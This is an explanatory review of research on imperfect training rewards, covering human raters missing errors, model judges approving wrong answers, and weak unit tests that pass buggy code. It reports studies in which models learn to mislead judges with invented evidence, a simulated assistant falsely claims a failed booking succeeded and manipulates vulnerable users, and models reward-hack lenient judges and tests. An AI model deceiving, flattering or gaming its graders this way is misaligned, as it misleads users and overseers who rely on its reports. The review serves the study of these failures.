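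Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose one answer from each pair of AI answers and explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected answer as the person's choice. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps. One participant had chosen an answer linking the name "morning star" to Venus, then defended the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

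A rater who misses a swap may still have made the original choice carefully and correctly. Wu also tested what a reward model learns from unreliable choices by reversing some of the labels in HH-RLHF. When half were reversed, the labels carried no information about which answer was better, and the correlation between the reward model's scores and answer length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39. Random mistakes by raters don't directly favor wrong answers, but they can make a reward model rely more on surface form.

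### An experiment with human judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors more convincing to people, using a reading task and a programming task with known answers.

In the reading task, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage, usually around 5,000 tokens, and argue for its choice. In the programming task, it had to write a Python program that would pass a full set of unit tests, 34 on average. Wen and colleagues used Llama 2 7B for reading and DeepSeek Coder 7B for programming. They first trained each model on examples of its task, then applied RLHF.

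They tried two reward models for the reading task, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. There weren't enough human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. This was meant to imitate people checking code, who usually wrote two or three simple tests in a pilot study. The two-test reward agreed with the human judges nearly as well as they agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

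The reading task was judged by 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and no judge knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

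Correctness barely changed, but approval rose in all three experiments:

| Experiment | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before → after | False acceptance rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

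In the paper's abstract, Wen and colleagues report that false acceptance rose by 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming. These figures are percentage points, and the increases relative to the starting rates are about 59% and 62%. They calculated false acceptance only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the result.

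Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss. It might defend one answer and then switch to the other, or invent evidence that had nothing to do with the question. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. On a question about open-access publishing, it supported the wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and a judge cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

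After RLHF, the programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Judges often resorted to testing them, and some wrong programs passed every test the judges wrote. In one case, the program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full test set but had a visible mistake. The program written after RLHF passed only 26.8% of the full set, but it passed all the judge's tests.

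The judges don't seem to have become lazier. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. However, the reading task gave them little chance to check the arguments. A 5,000-token passage has roughly 3,700 words and would take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Even before RLHF, they misjudged over 40% of the answers, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

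Wen and colleagues also trained the models with a correct reward, based on the right answer or the full set of tests. Correctness improved, and false acceptance rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the flaws in the reward caused most of the effect.

### The missing story

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a re-examination on the ICLR 2026 program, raises the question of whether those flaws were realistic. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in the code that the reward models in the reading task never saw the passage, only the question, the two possible answers, and the model's choice and argument. The reward models could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it, so d in the selection argument was close to zero.

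The model also had too little information during training. The code cut each passage to its first 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the usual length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough to determine the answer. Most of the time, the model could only guess and make the guess sound good. When they repeated the original training with the Chatbot Arena reward, the model learned to choose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

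In that repetition, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. The researchers then gave the full passage to both the reward model and the model in training. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, which can handle longer texts, and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from about 50% to about 70% during RLHF, and the reward rose with it.

It isn't clear how much each change contributed. When Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but withheld the passage again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage mattered. Unlike in the original experiment, though, accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose. The newer model or the new prompts must have prevented that, but nobody tested them separately. The new prompts also describe a program that marks whether each quotation really appears in the passage. The original training lacked this check,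 which makes invented quotations easier to penalize.

The rerun covered only one of the three experiments. It shows that RLHF can improve accuracy on this task when the models have the information they need. But it had no human judges, so it didn't test whether people would catch the remaining errors, about three in ten answers. Accuracy and false acceptance can rise together, as in the example with obvious and subtle errors.

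The programming experiment has milder versions of the same problem. The experiment's code cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. But the reward came from two easy tests, so the results are at least as much about training on weak tests as about training on human approval.

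Wen and colleagues replied that the flawed supervision was deliberate. They withheld the passage to simulate a person who doesn't have time to check every argument against a long text. They still call the result unintended because they hadn't told the models to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded deception. They also said that popular training software commonly shortens texts, and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones.

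The reply reasonably defends the reward model, since a rater with no time to read the passage is in much the same position. It is less convincing about the shortened passages, because hiding part of the passage from the model in training doesn't simulate a weakness in the raters, and it removes the main alternative to bluffing. The paper doesn't explain either choice. Its list of training data omits the passage from the reward models' inputs, but also from the other model's inputs, even though that model saw part of the passage.

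People with access to the full passage did accept more of the wrong answers after RLHF, but it is disputed whether ordinary training would produce answers like the ones they saw. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to write convincing errors when the reward model can't detect them and the model often can't find the right answer, but weak evidence about how often this happens in training where both models have the information they need. Repeating the human study with full passages, and varying only what the reward model sees, would help settle the question.

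### Paid raters and ordinary users

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in real products trained on user feedback. Their doubts are about the more common kind of RLHF, which uses paid raters.

A developer has much more control over paid raters than over users. It can give raters instructions, reference material and enough time, and test them on questions with known answers. Wen and colleagues dropped ten of the 45 people they first hired for the reading task, mainly for low accuracy or for agreeing with everything. Users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for their own reasons, often before they can tell whether the answer was right. But users sometimes know more than a rater would. Someone who runs a program on real data may find a mistake that a rater reading the code would miss.

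Shapira and colleagues suggest that people who rate answers to their own questions will bias a reward model more than independent raters do, because they will favor answers that share their misconceptions. Chatbot Arena users rate answers to their own questions, and the large lead for agreement with invalid moral claims in that dataset fits the idea. Across all claims, though, the lead was slightly larger in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers made the choices. The datasets also contain different questions and answers, so comparing them can't show whether Shapira and colleagues are right.

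The clearest demonstration with user feedback is a simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, a user asks the assistant to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, and the assistant learned to report that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

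A false booking confirmation looks plausible, and only checking the booking system would expose the error. Every user in this setting is vulnerable because none of them can see what the tool did.

Williams and colleagues simulated conversations with a therapy chatbot in which only 2% of users gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged harmful behavior, such as drug use. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while behaving normally with the rest. Adding safety training or filtering the training data with a model judge helped in some settings, but in others it led to subtler manipulation. Standard tests often showed no increase in sycophancy.

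Real users may be harder to exploit. The descriptions of the vulnerable simulated users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which probably made them easy for the model to identify. The ratings also came from models acting on the researchers' assumptions about how such people respond. The booking result requires only that people dislike hearing about a failure and can't see it for themselves. Twiss's guess about coding assistants that hide a missing column is similar, except that users show approval by accepting the code instead of giving a thumbs-up.

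In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

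The company called this an early assessment, and it didn't isolate the effect of the ratings. The complaints were also about flattery and validation of users' doubts and anger, not false facts or broken code. The case still shows, in a real product, how approval can mislead a developer. Before the release, some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, mainly because the users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI based that judgment partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings that it had added to the training reward.

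## Training a model against a judge that sees only its answer

Developers often train on a language model's verdicts instead of people's ratings, and sometimes a model judges its own answers. This works only if the verdicts track whether the answers are correct. Zhou (2026) tested whether they do in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, using a task where correctness is easy to establish.

The task was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers. In the main experiment, Qwen3 4B, a small open model, answered 128 problems four times each. The same model then judged every answer without an answer key. It was given the problem, the final number and the brief working that came with it, and it scored the answer from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 or more counted as acceptance. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same problem and used direct preference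 optimization, which needs no separate reward model, to train the model to prefer the accepted ones.

After two rounds of training, Zhou tested the model on 1,319 new problems, using a hidden answer key to measure accuracy. On average over three runs, the judge accepted 72% of the answers before training and 94% after. Accuracy stayed at about 20%. After three more rounds, acceptance was near 90% and accuracy was still flat, measured on a smaller sample.

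Training barely changed the number of wrong answers, but it changed what they looked like. Zhou gave the same original judge a sample of answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after. The wrong answers it accepted after training were shorter on average, with tidy working and bad arithmetic, so a preference for longer answers doesn't fully explain the increase.

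### The gap between acceptance and accuracy

With *a* again for the model's accuracy and *f* for the judge's false acceptance rate, let *m* be the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. The judge accepts a(1 − m) of all answers because they are correct and (1 − a)f although they are wrong. Subtracting the accuracy *a* from the total gives

acceptance − accuracy = (1 − a)f − am

With a = 0.2, f = 0.9 and m = 0.03, the gap is 0.72 − 0.006, or about 0.71. Zhou measured 0.735.

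The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything (f = 1 and m = 0). It is then 1 − a, or 0.8 for a model with 20% accuracy. This limit is true by arithmetic, since acceptance can't exceed 100%, though Zhou calls it falsifiable. It becomes a real prediction only if training leaves accuracy unchanged, as it did here.

The gap can be small even when the judge is bad. When Zhou let the model reason before answering, it started at about 84% accuracy on a related set of problems, and the gap after training was only 0.086. The gap was small because there were fewer wrong answers, but the judge still accepted 54% of them.

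The judge was also poor before training. By the same arithmetic, about 72% of the answers it accepted at the start were wrong, compared with about 79% after training. Training made the accepted answers only somewhat less reliable, but it raised the acceptance rate by 22 points, and a developer who watched only that rate would have concluded that the model was learning mathematics.

To test whether the judge's verdicts caused this, Zhou repeated the training with the same method and data, but trained the model to prefer answers that matched the answer key. The gap changed by less than one point, and accuracy rose by about three. In the corresponding runs with the judge, acceptance rose by 14 points and accuracy didn't improve.

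### Panels of judges

A model might learn the quirks of one particular judge, which a different judge would notice. Zhou gave the answers to four other models that had taken no part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
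| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from one run, the one of the three in which the panel was misled least. Averaged over all three runs, the panel accepted 65% of the wrong answers after training. Every judge was misled more often after training, though Llama's rate rose by only nine points, and all of them were already lenient before it.

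If the three panel members' mistakes were independent, all three would accept a wrong answer about 47% of the time (0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92). They did so 55% of the time, which is hardly better than Llama alone. Training the model directly against the panel raised the panel's false acceptance rate from 41% to 73%, and that of Qwen3 14B, which wasn't on the panel, from 56% to 85%.

Zhou explains this with a simple model in which every judge responds to how plausible an answer looks. If an answer is plausible enough to pass all the judges, no rule for counting their votes can reject it. Real judges surely differ in other ways, but the same pattern appears in tests that involve no training.

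Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. A standard formula converts the correlation between their errors into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With k = 9 and r = 0.391, this gives 9/4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/r, or about 2.6.

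When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate but independent judges would be right about 99.99% of the time. The best single judge roughly matched or beat the panel on all three sets of language questions. Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 people and deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. But the result was almost the same on a task of choosing the better of two answers, where the panel was worth two independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten open models provided as much information as about 3.5 independent votes.

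### Selection without training

A judge can also favor plausible errors when nobody trains the model. Zhou had Qwen3 1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 recent coding problems, used the model's own verdicts to choose one per problem, and measured correctness with hidden unit tests. The gap between acceptance and correctness grew from 0.20 with one program per problem to 0.588 with 16 to choose from, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

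The gap also depended on how Zhou worded the judge's instructions. With a strict instruction, Llama 3.1 8B accepted fewer programs than were correct, for a gap of −0.106. A lenient instruction raised the gap to 0.722 on the same programs.

*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) found the same problem with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs per round, and the two with the best scores became the starting point for the next round. Half of the score came from Claude Opus 4.8 as judge and half from a few unit tests.

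One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch. The winning program merged 1–2 and 3–4 into 1–4, although they don't touch. Opus's evaluation cited the line responsible as a reason for a perfect score. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 but failed hidden tests. The problem appeared in the first round, so the selection seems to have kept a common mistake rather than found a rare one.

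A bigger judge might not have helped. When Gozel asked the models to solve the interval task themselves, Opus succeeded in one of three attempts and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in all three. With Haiku as the judge, only four of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. On two of the four tasks, Sonnet wrote correct programs from the start, so there was nothing to exploit.

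Using a judge to select answers can also work. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), the gain from choosing the best of several answers to open-ended questions grew from 7.8 points with four answers to 17.2 with 40. But the final scores came from GPT-OSS-120B, and one of the two judges was a smaller model from the same family, so the scorer and the judge may give high scores to the same errors.

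*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a smaller benefit from using a judge to pick the best of four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The judge captured only 21% of the improvement over a random pick that perfect selection would have achieved, partly because its coarse scores produced ties in 67% of comparisons. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised this share from 21% to 61%.

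### Making the judge answer first

Zhou told the judge to solve each problem before scoring the answer and to reject when uncertain. On a sample of 128 problems, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's, and to accept only a match. This cut false acceptance to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the model's answer throughout.

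Suppose the correct answer is 36 and the model gives 42 with persuasive working. A judge that has committed to 36, or to a mistaken answer of 40, must reject it. Only a judge that has also arrived at 42 will accept. If the judge works independently, its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate on these problems. Qwen3 4B solved 93% of the problems without seeing the model's answer, which puts the limit at about 7%.

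The model had 20% accuracy when answering but solved 93% of the problems as a judge, probably because Zhou suppressed its reasoning when it answered and let it reason when it judged. The ordinary judge had at most 256 tokens and could return only scores and an explanation. In a later experiment with a Gemma model, the solver that replaced the ordinary judge could reason and use up to 2,048 tokens. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra reasoning and tokens, not from committing to an answer first. Letting the ordinary judge reason with the same token limit would separate the two effects.

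The remedy also works as a training reward. Zhou repeated the original training with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer. In three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This stopped the misleading rise in acceptance, but the model's accuracy in mathematics stayed flat.

This method does little to protect a judge that can't solve the problem. In the coding test, having the judge commit to its own solution first cut the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for Qwen3 8B, but the gap grew from 0.588 to 0.637 for Qwen3 1.7B, whose solutions were mostly wrong.

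Gozel saw both outcomes with Opus. On the interval task, no wrong program got a high score in either run. This may be partly luck, because Opus solved the task in only one of three separate attempts. On a task about reading durations from text, Opus committed to a program that accepted malformed input, and the number of wrong programs with high scores rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. In one run, the programs ended up with a hidden test score of 0.667, the same as the judge's own solution, while the evaluator reported 0.99.

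The study covered only four short tasks, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators. Still, it suggests having the judge solve some of the tasks and checking its solutions before relying on it. Asking each judge to solve all four tasks three times cost no more than about 15 pence.

The judge's errors also need to differ from the model's. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers. When a model that had answered wrongly tried again without seeing its first answer, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time. All six were also more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors.

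A comparison of ten larger models supports the same conclusion. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) found that the models whose judgments agreed more often with their own outputs also repeated more mistakes that doctors had confirmed. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to treat a model's agreement with itself as evidence that the model is right.

Finally, the judge needs an answer it can match, such as a number. Two good explanations of the same event may have hardly a sentence in common. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that giving the judge a reference answer raised its average accuracy on right and wrong answers from 64.5% to 91.9% on a task where a correct answer repeats the reference. For summaries, where many versions are acceptable, the reference alone was no better than having no reference.

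Developers don't seem to use the remedy much. Gozel examined 24 default judge settings in eight popular evaluation packages, and none required the judge to commit to its own answer before seeing the one it was grading. Nine included an instruction to work through the problem with the answer already in view, which is close to the instruction in Zhou's test under which false acceptance was still 71.9%.

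### How far the result reaches

Zhou deliberately lowered the model's accuracy by making it answer in a fixed format with its reasoning turned off. In that format, models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters all ended with gaps of 0.53 to 0.64 on the smaller sample. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the model was right 89% of the time, and acceptance stayed slightly below accuracy.

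The effect also varied between models and runs. With Gemma 3 12B as both model and judge, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two. Llama 3.1 8B showed a weaker effect, probably because, as a judge, it accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start.

The fixed format may also matter because it left the model little chance to earn approval by being right, since even training on the answer key raised accuracy by only three points. Cutting most of the passage in the reading experiment on human approval created a similar problem. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, used a setup in which the model could produce correct answers. They trained a base version of the same 4-billion-parameter model on the same kind of problems, let it reason, and rewarded it according to the probability it assigned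 to "Yes" as the answer to "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did with the real answer key.

With further training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the model began to fill its working with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". A panel of four models didn't prevent the collapse, but showing the judge the correct answer for 1% of the problems largely did. So a model trained on a judge's approval may improve at first and only later learn to exploit the judge. A small set of known answers can help prevent this as well as reveal it.

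In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on puzzles that involve combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. These puzzles are much easier to check than to solve. With the most explicit of four judging instructions, the model improved about as much as it did with a mechanical check. With each of the other three, it learned to exploit the judge.

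In another test by Simonds and colleagues, GPT-4o judged a small model's solutions to calculus problems, and the model's score on a competition exam rose from 50% to 67%. GPT-4o itself scored 42%, which suggests that a judge doesn't always have to be better than the model at solving the problems. Integration is a favorable case, because differentiating the answer is usually easier than finding it.

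There is less evidence on large models. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each answer against a list of criteria. They counted how often three stronger models all disagreed when GPT-4o-mini newly gave credit for a criterion. For the smallest model, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training, and the larger two showed the same pattern. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% for the smallest model. By this measure, which relies on the judgments of other models, a better judge helped a lot.

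Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that small models trained against model judges could learn to mislead much larger ones, and that using a bigger judge that didn't reason first delayed this but didn't prevent it.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) found more encouraging results on difficult mathematics. Models judged the steps in their own solutions accurately more often than they got those steps right. This is a low standard, because a judge that called every step correct would be accurate exactly as often as the steps were right.

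*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) is the best counterexample on a large model. Shao and colleagues trained a model to write proofs that a model judge would score highly, and experts who graded its best proofs found that it had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. But they had first trained the judge on proofs scored by experts, and a second model checked whether the faults the judge reported were real. They also kept retraining the judge on new proofs as the proof writer improved. In the last two rounds, automatic labels entirely replaced the experts' scores, and spot checks showed that they agreed well with expert opinion. This is a much stronger check than having a model approve its own answers, so its success doesn't contradict Zhou's result.

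None of these experiments shows that the errors would fool people. Zhou's judges were all models, most of them small. A person could find many of the mistakes by redoing the arithmetic on paper.

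## Wrong programs that pass the tests used as a reward

For code, a developer can replace the model judge with unit tests. Each test runs the program on one input and compares the result with the expected answer, so tidy layout and confident comments earn nothing. But the tests cover only the inputs that somebody chose. Suppose the task is to find the largest product of any two numbers in a list, and a model writes:

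```python
def max_product(nums):
    nums = sorted(nums)
    return nums[-1] * nums[-2]
```

The function multiplies the two largest numbers, and it passes these three tests:

```python
assert max_product([1, 2, 3]) == 6
assert max_product([4, 0, 5, 2]) == 20
assert max_product([7, 1, 7]) == 49
```

The program fails a fourth test, `assert max_product([-10, -9, 1, 2]) == 90`, because it returns 2. The correct answer is the product of the two negative numbers, and the first three tests didn't expose the error because their lists contain no negative numbers. A compiler wouldn't catch it either.

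Tests can also reject correct programs. *CodeAssay* (2026) describes a coding benchmark whose reviewers found that 59 of the draft test suites accepted wrong programs. The reviewers then repaired the tests and task descriptions and regraded 1,890 stored programs. The verdict changed for 170 programs, 83 from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass.

### How many test suites accept a wrong fix

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for such gaps in two public sets of tasks, SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym. Each task is to fix a real problem in an open-source Python project, and the grader runs tests from that project. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write fixes that were deliberately wrong but might pass, then ran the tests on them.

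The first version of Rajan's paper reported that the tests accepted a wrong fix on 14 of 49 SWE-bench tasks (28.5%) and four of 16 R2E-Gym tasks (25%). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, still quotes these figures, but Rajan has since corrected them. On three of the 14 SWE-bench tasks, the supposedly wrong fixes that passed turned out to behave like the correct one, which leaves 11 of 49, or 22.4%. Rajan hadn't kept the R2E-Gym fixes, so the corrected figure for that set is somewhere between two and four of 16.

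The rate also depends on whether the model can see part of the correct fix. Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced a fix that passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct one on 57.8% of the SWE-bench tasks when it could, and on 32.0% when it couldn't. Nobody read those fixes, and some may be valid alternatives.

Wrong fixes can still pass the tests in newer benchmarks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a cleanup that repaired or removed 480 of 731 tasks, but in a sample of 100 tasks from the cleaned-up benchmark, Rajan found wrong fixes that passed the tests for 23. One was supposed to rewrite search queries but was only a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another added a security option that rejected only the two arguments used in the tests.

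These are deliberate attacks, so they show what the tests can miss, not what models normally submit. Rajan examined 1,344 passing fixes from the five top models on another benchmark, DeepSWE 1.1, and strict review confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong, which is a lower bound. A different tool, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing runs on the same benchmark, but with different models and a different standard of proof, so the true rate could be almost anywhere between the two figures.

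A model asked to write better tests may write incorrect ones. Of the 105 new tests that Rajan could evaluate, 65 failed on the correct fix. In one run, a model judge reported that seven of eight weak test suites had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one of those repairs.

### The same tasks with two sets of tests

In July 2026, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested what happens to a model that trains on weak tests, which an audit can't show. It used 250 tasks from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests per task. A later project, MBPP+, generated about 105 more tests for each task.

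Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small open model, with a reward for programs that passed either the original tests or the extra tests. Everything else was the same, including the tasks, the settings and the 400 training steps. Zhang ran each version five times with different random seeds, then evaluated both versions on 292 new tasks, using extra tests for both. Zhang repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Llama 3.2 1B.

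The training method, group relative policy optimization, has the model write eight programs for a task and compares their rewards. A program that passes gets 1 and a program that fails gets 0. Then

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the `max_product` function above is the only one of eight programs to pass. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.33. The wrong function gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each of the other seven gets about −0.38. If one of those seven handled negative numbers correctly but failed because of a small mistake elsewhere, training would still make it less likely.

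If a correct program also passes, both get an advantage of about +1.73, so the reward doesn't favor the correct one. If all eight programs pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

Some programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. I'll call these *disputed*, because the extra tests are sometimes wrong. One task asks for the length of the longest run of capital letters in a string. The expected answers for its extra tests came from a reference solution with a bug, so 48 of the 102 tests have the wrong expected answer. For "Aaa", the expected answer is 0 instead of 1.

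In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every passing program was disputed, so only disputed programs received positive advantage.

### What the weak tests changed

Zhang preregistered part of the study, fixing the analysis and the criteria before collecting the relevant data. The rest is exploratory, and the paper labels each claim accordingly. These are the main results for the Qwen model:

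| Question | Result | Preregistered |
|---|---|---|
| How much higher was the reward with the original tests? | 8.37 percentage points | No |
| How many disputed programs had real bugs? | 1,342 of 2,821 (47.6%) | No |
| How much better did training on the extra tests do on new tasks? | 0.20 points (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74) | Yes |
| Did the disputed share of rewarded programs grow? | 14.5% in the first quarter of training, 15.2% in the last; no clear trend | Yes |
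| Did the untrained models already make the same errors? | Yes, on 9 of 11 tasks | No |

About 59% of the programs earned the reward under the original tests, and about 50% did under the extra tests. The two models were almost equally good on new tasks, so a developer who saw only the reward would overestimate the first model.

Zhang classified all 2,821 disputed programs under written rules to find out how many were really wrong. The share with real bugs fell from 68.8% to 59.9% and then to 47.6% as Zhang changed the rules to excuse more failures caused by bad tests, unclear tasks or time limits. The interval for the last figure is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because many of the programs come from the same few tasks. The shares for the other two models were 45.4% and 62.8%, though Zhang checked the second of these least thoroughly. For the Qwen model, programs with real bugs received about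 7% of all the rewards.

The small difference on new tasks is harder to interpret. Zhang decided in advance that a loss under 1.5 points would be acceptable, and the upper bound on the loss was 0.75. But training improved the model by only about 2 points on these tasks, so a loss of 0.75 would be about a third of the gain. The extra tests also replaced the original ones instead of adding to them, and they have faults of their own, so the experiment compares two imperfect rewards.

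An average could also hide damage on particular kinds of task. On the 47 new MBPP tasks where the original tests were weak, the model trained on the extra tests scored 1.6 points higher. But five tasks accounted for 60% of that gap, and with DeepSeek-Coder the model trained on the extra tests scored 1.4 points lower. Zhang treats this only as an association.

### Old errors or new ones

Zhang concludes that training selected errors the models already made and didn't teach them new ones. The disputed share of rewarded programs was near its long-run level from the first few steps. Before training, Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs per task and counted how many of the passing ones failed the extra tests. This count predicted how tasks would rank by disputed rewards during training (a rank correlation of 0.80, and a preregistered result). On tasks this check had flagged, 45.9% of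 the rewarded programs were disputed, compared with 2.1% on the others.

Zhang also sampled all three untrained models on 11 tasks with persistent disputed programs. On nine of them, the typical disputed output made up at least as large a share of the disputed programs before training as after. This is weaker evidence about bugs because, on at least three of the nine tasks, Zhang's audit notes attribute most of the disputed programs to other causes: the extra tests used invalid inputs, the task didn't say what to do with an empty string, or the program was correct but slow.

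The share of rewarded programs with confirmed bugs is better evidence, because its trend was also roughly flat in all three models. But this share would stay flat if correct and buggy programs that pass the tests became more common at the same rate. The flat share shows no selection only in the sense that the mix of accepted programs didn't shift toward bugs, and training could still have made buggy programs more common.

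Longer training might have changed the result, so Zhang preregistered runs of 800 steps with the other two models. The share of groups in which only disputed programs passed didn't grow. The statistical test was fairly sensitive for DeepSeek-Coder, but for Llama it would have missed a rise of about four percentage points 63% of the time.

Stronger models can recognize many of these errors by reading the code. Given one buggy program and one good one from the small models, GPT-5.6 would rank the good one higher about 96% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would do so about 89% of the time, but only 62% of the time for programs it had written itself.

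### Random and persistent grading errors

Training can tolerate a surprising number of random grading errors. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of programs. They made a fresh random choice each time a task came up. Reversing the results changes the sign of every advantage, so if this happens with probability p,

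average advantage = (1 − p) × advantage − p × advantage = (1 − 2p) × advantage

When p is 0.2, a correct program that should get a reward of +2.65 gets +1.59 on average, so the signal is weaker but still has the correct sign.

Scores stayed within 1 point of those from training without errors at error rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%, though the intervals include larger losses. At 40% they dropped substantially. Reversing the results of individual programs seemed to do more harm, lowering scores by a few points at a rate of only 10%, but Plesner and colleagues ran each of these tests only twice for this model.

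*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a theory of random errors. Training should improve the model as long as the tests accept a larger share of correct programs than of wrong ones. If the two shares are equal, the model learns nothing, and if the tests accept a larger share of the wrong programs, it gets worse.

The errors of a weak test suite don't average out like this. The three tests above accept the faulty `max_product` every time the model writes it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) showed in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* how much damage a persistent error can do. They trained models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters to add and subtract decimals, using a grader that was perfect except for specific faults they had built in.

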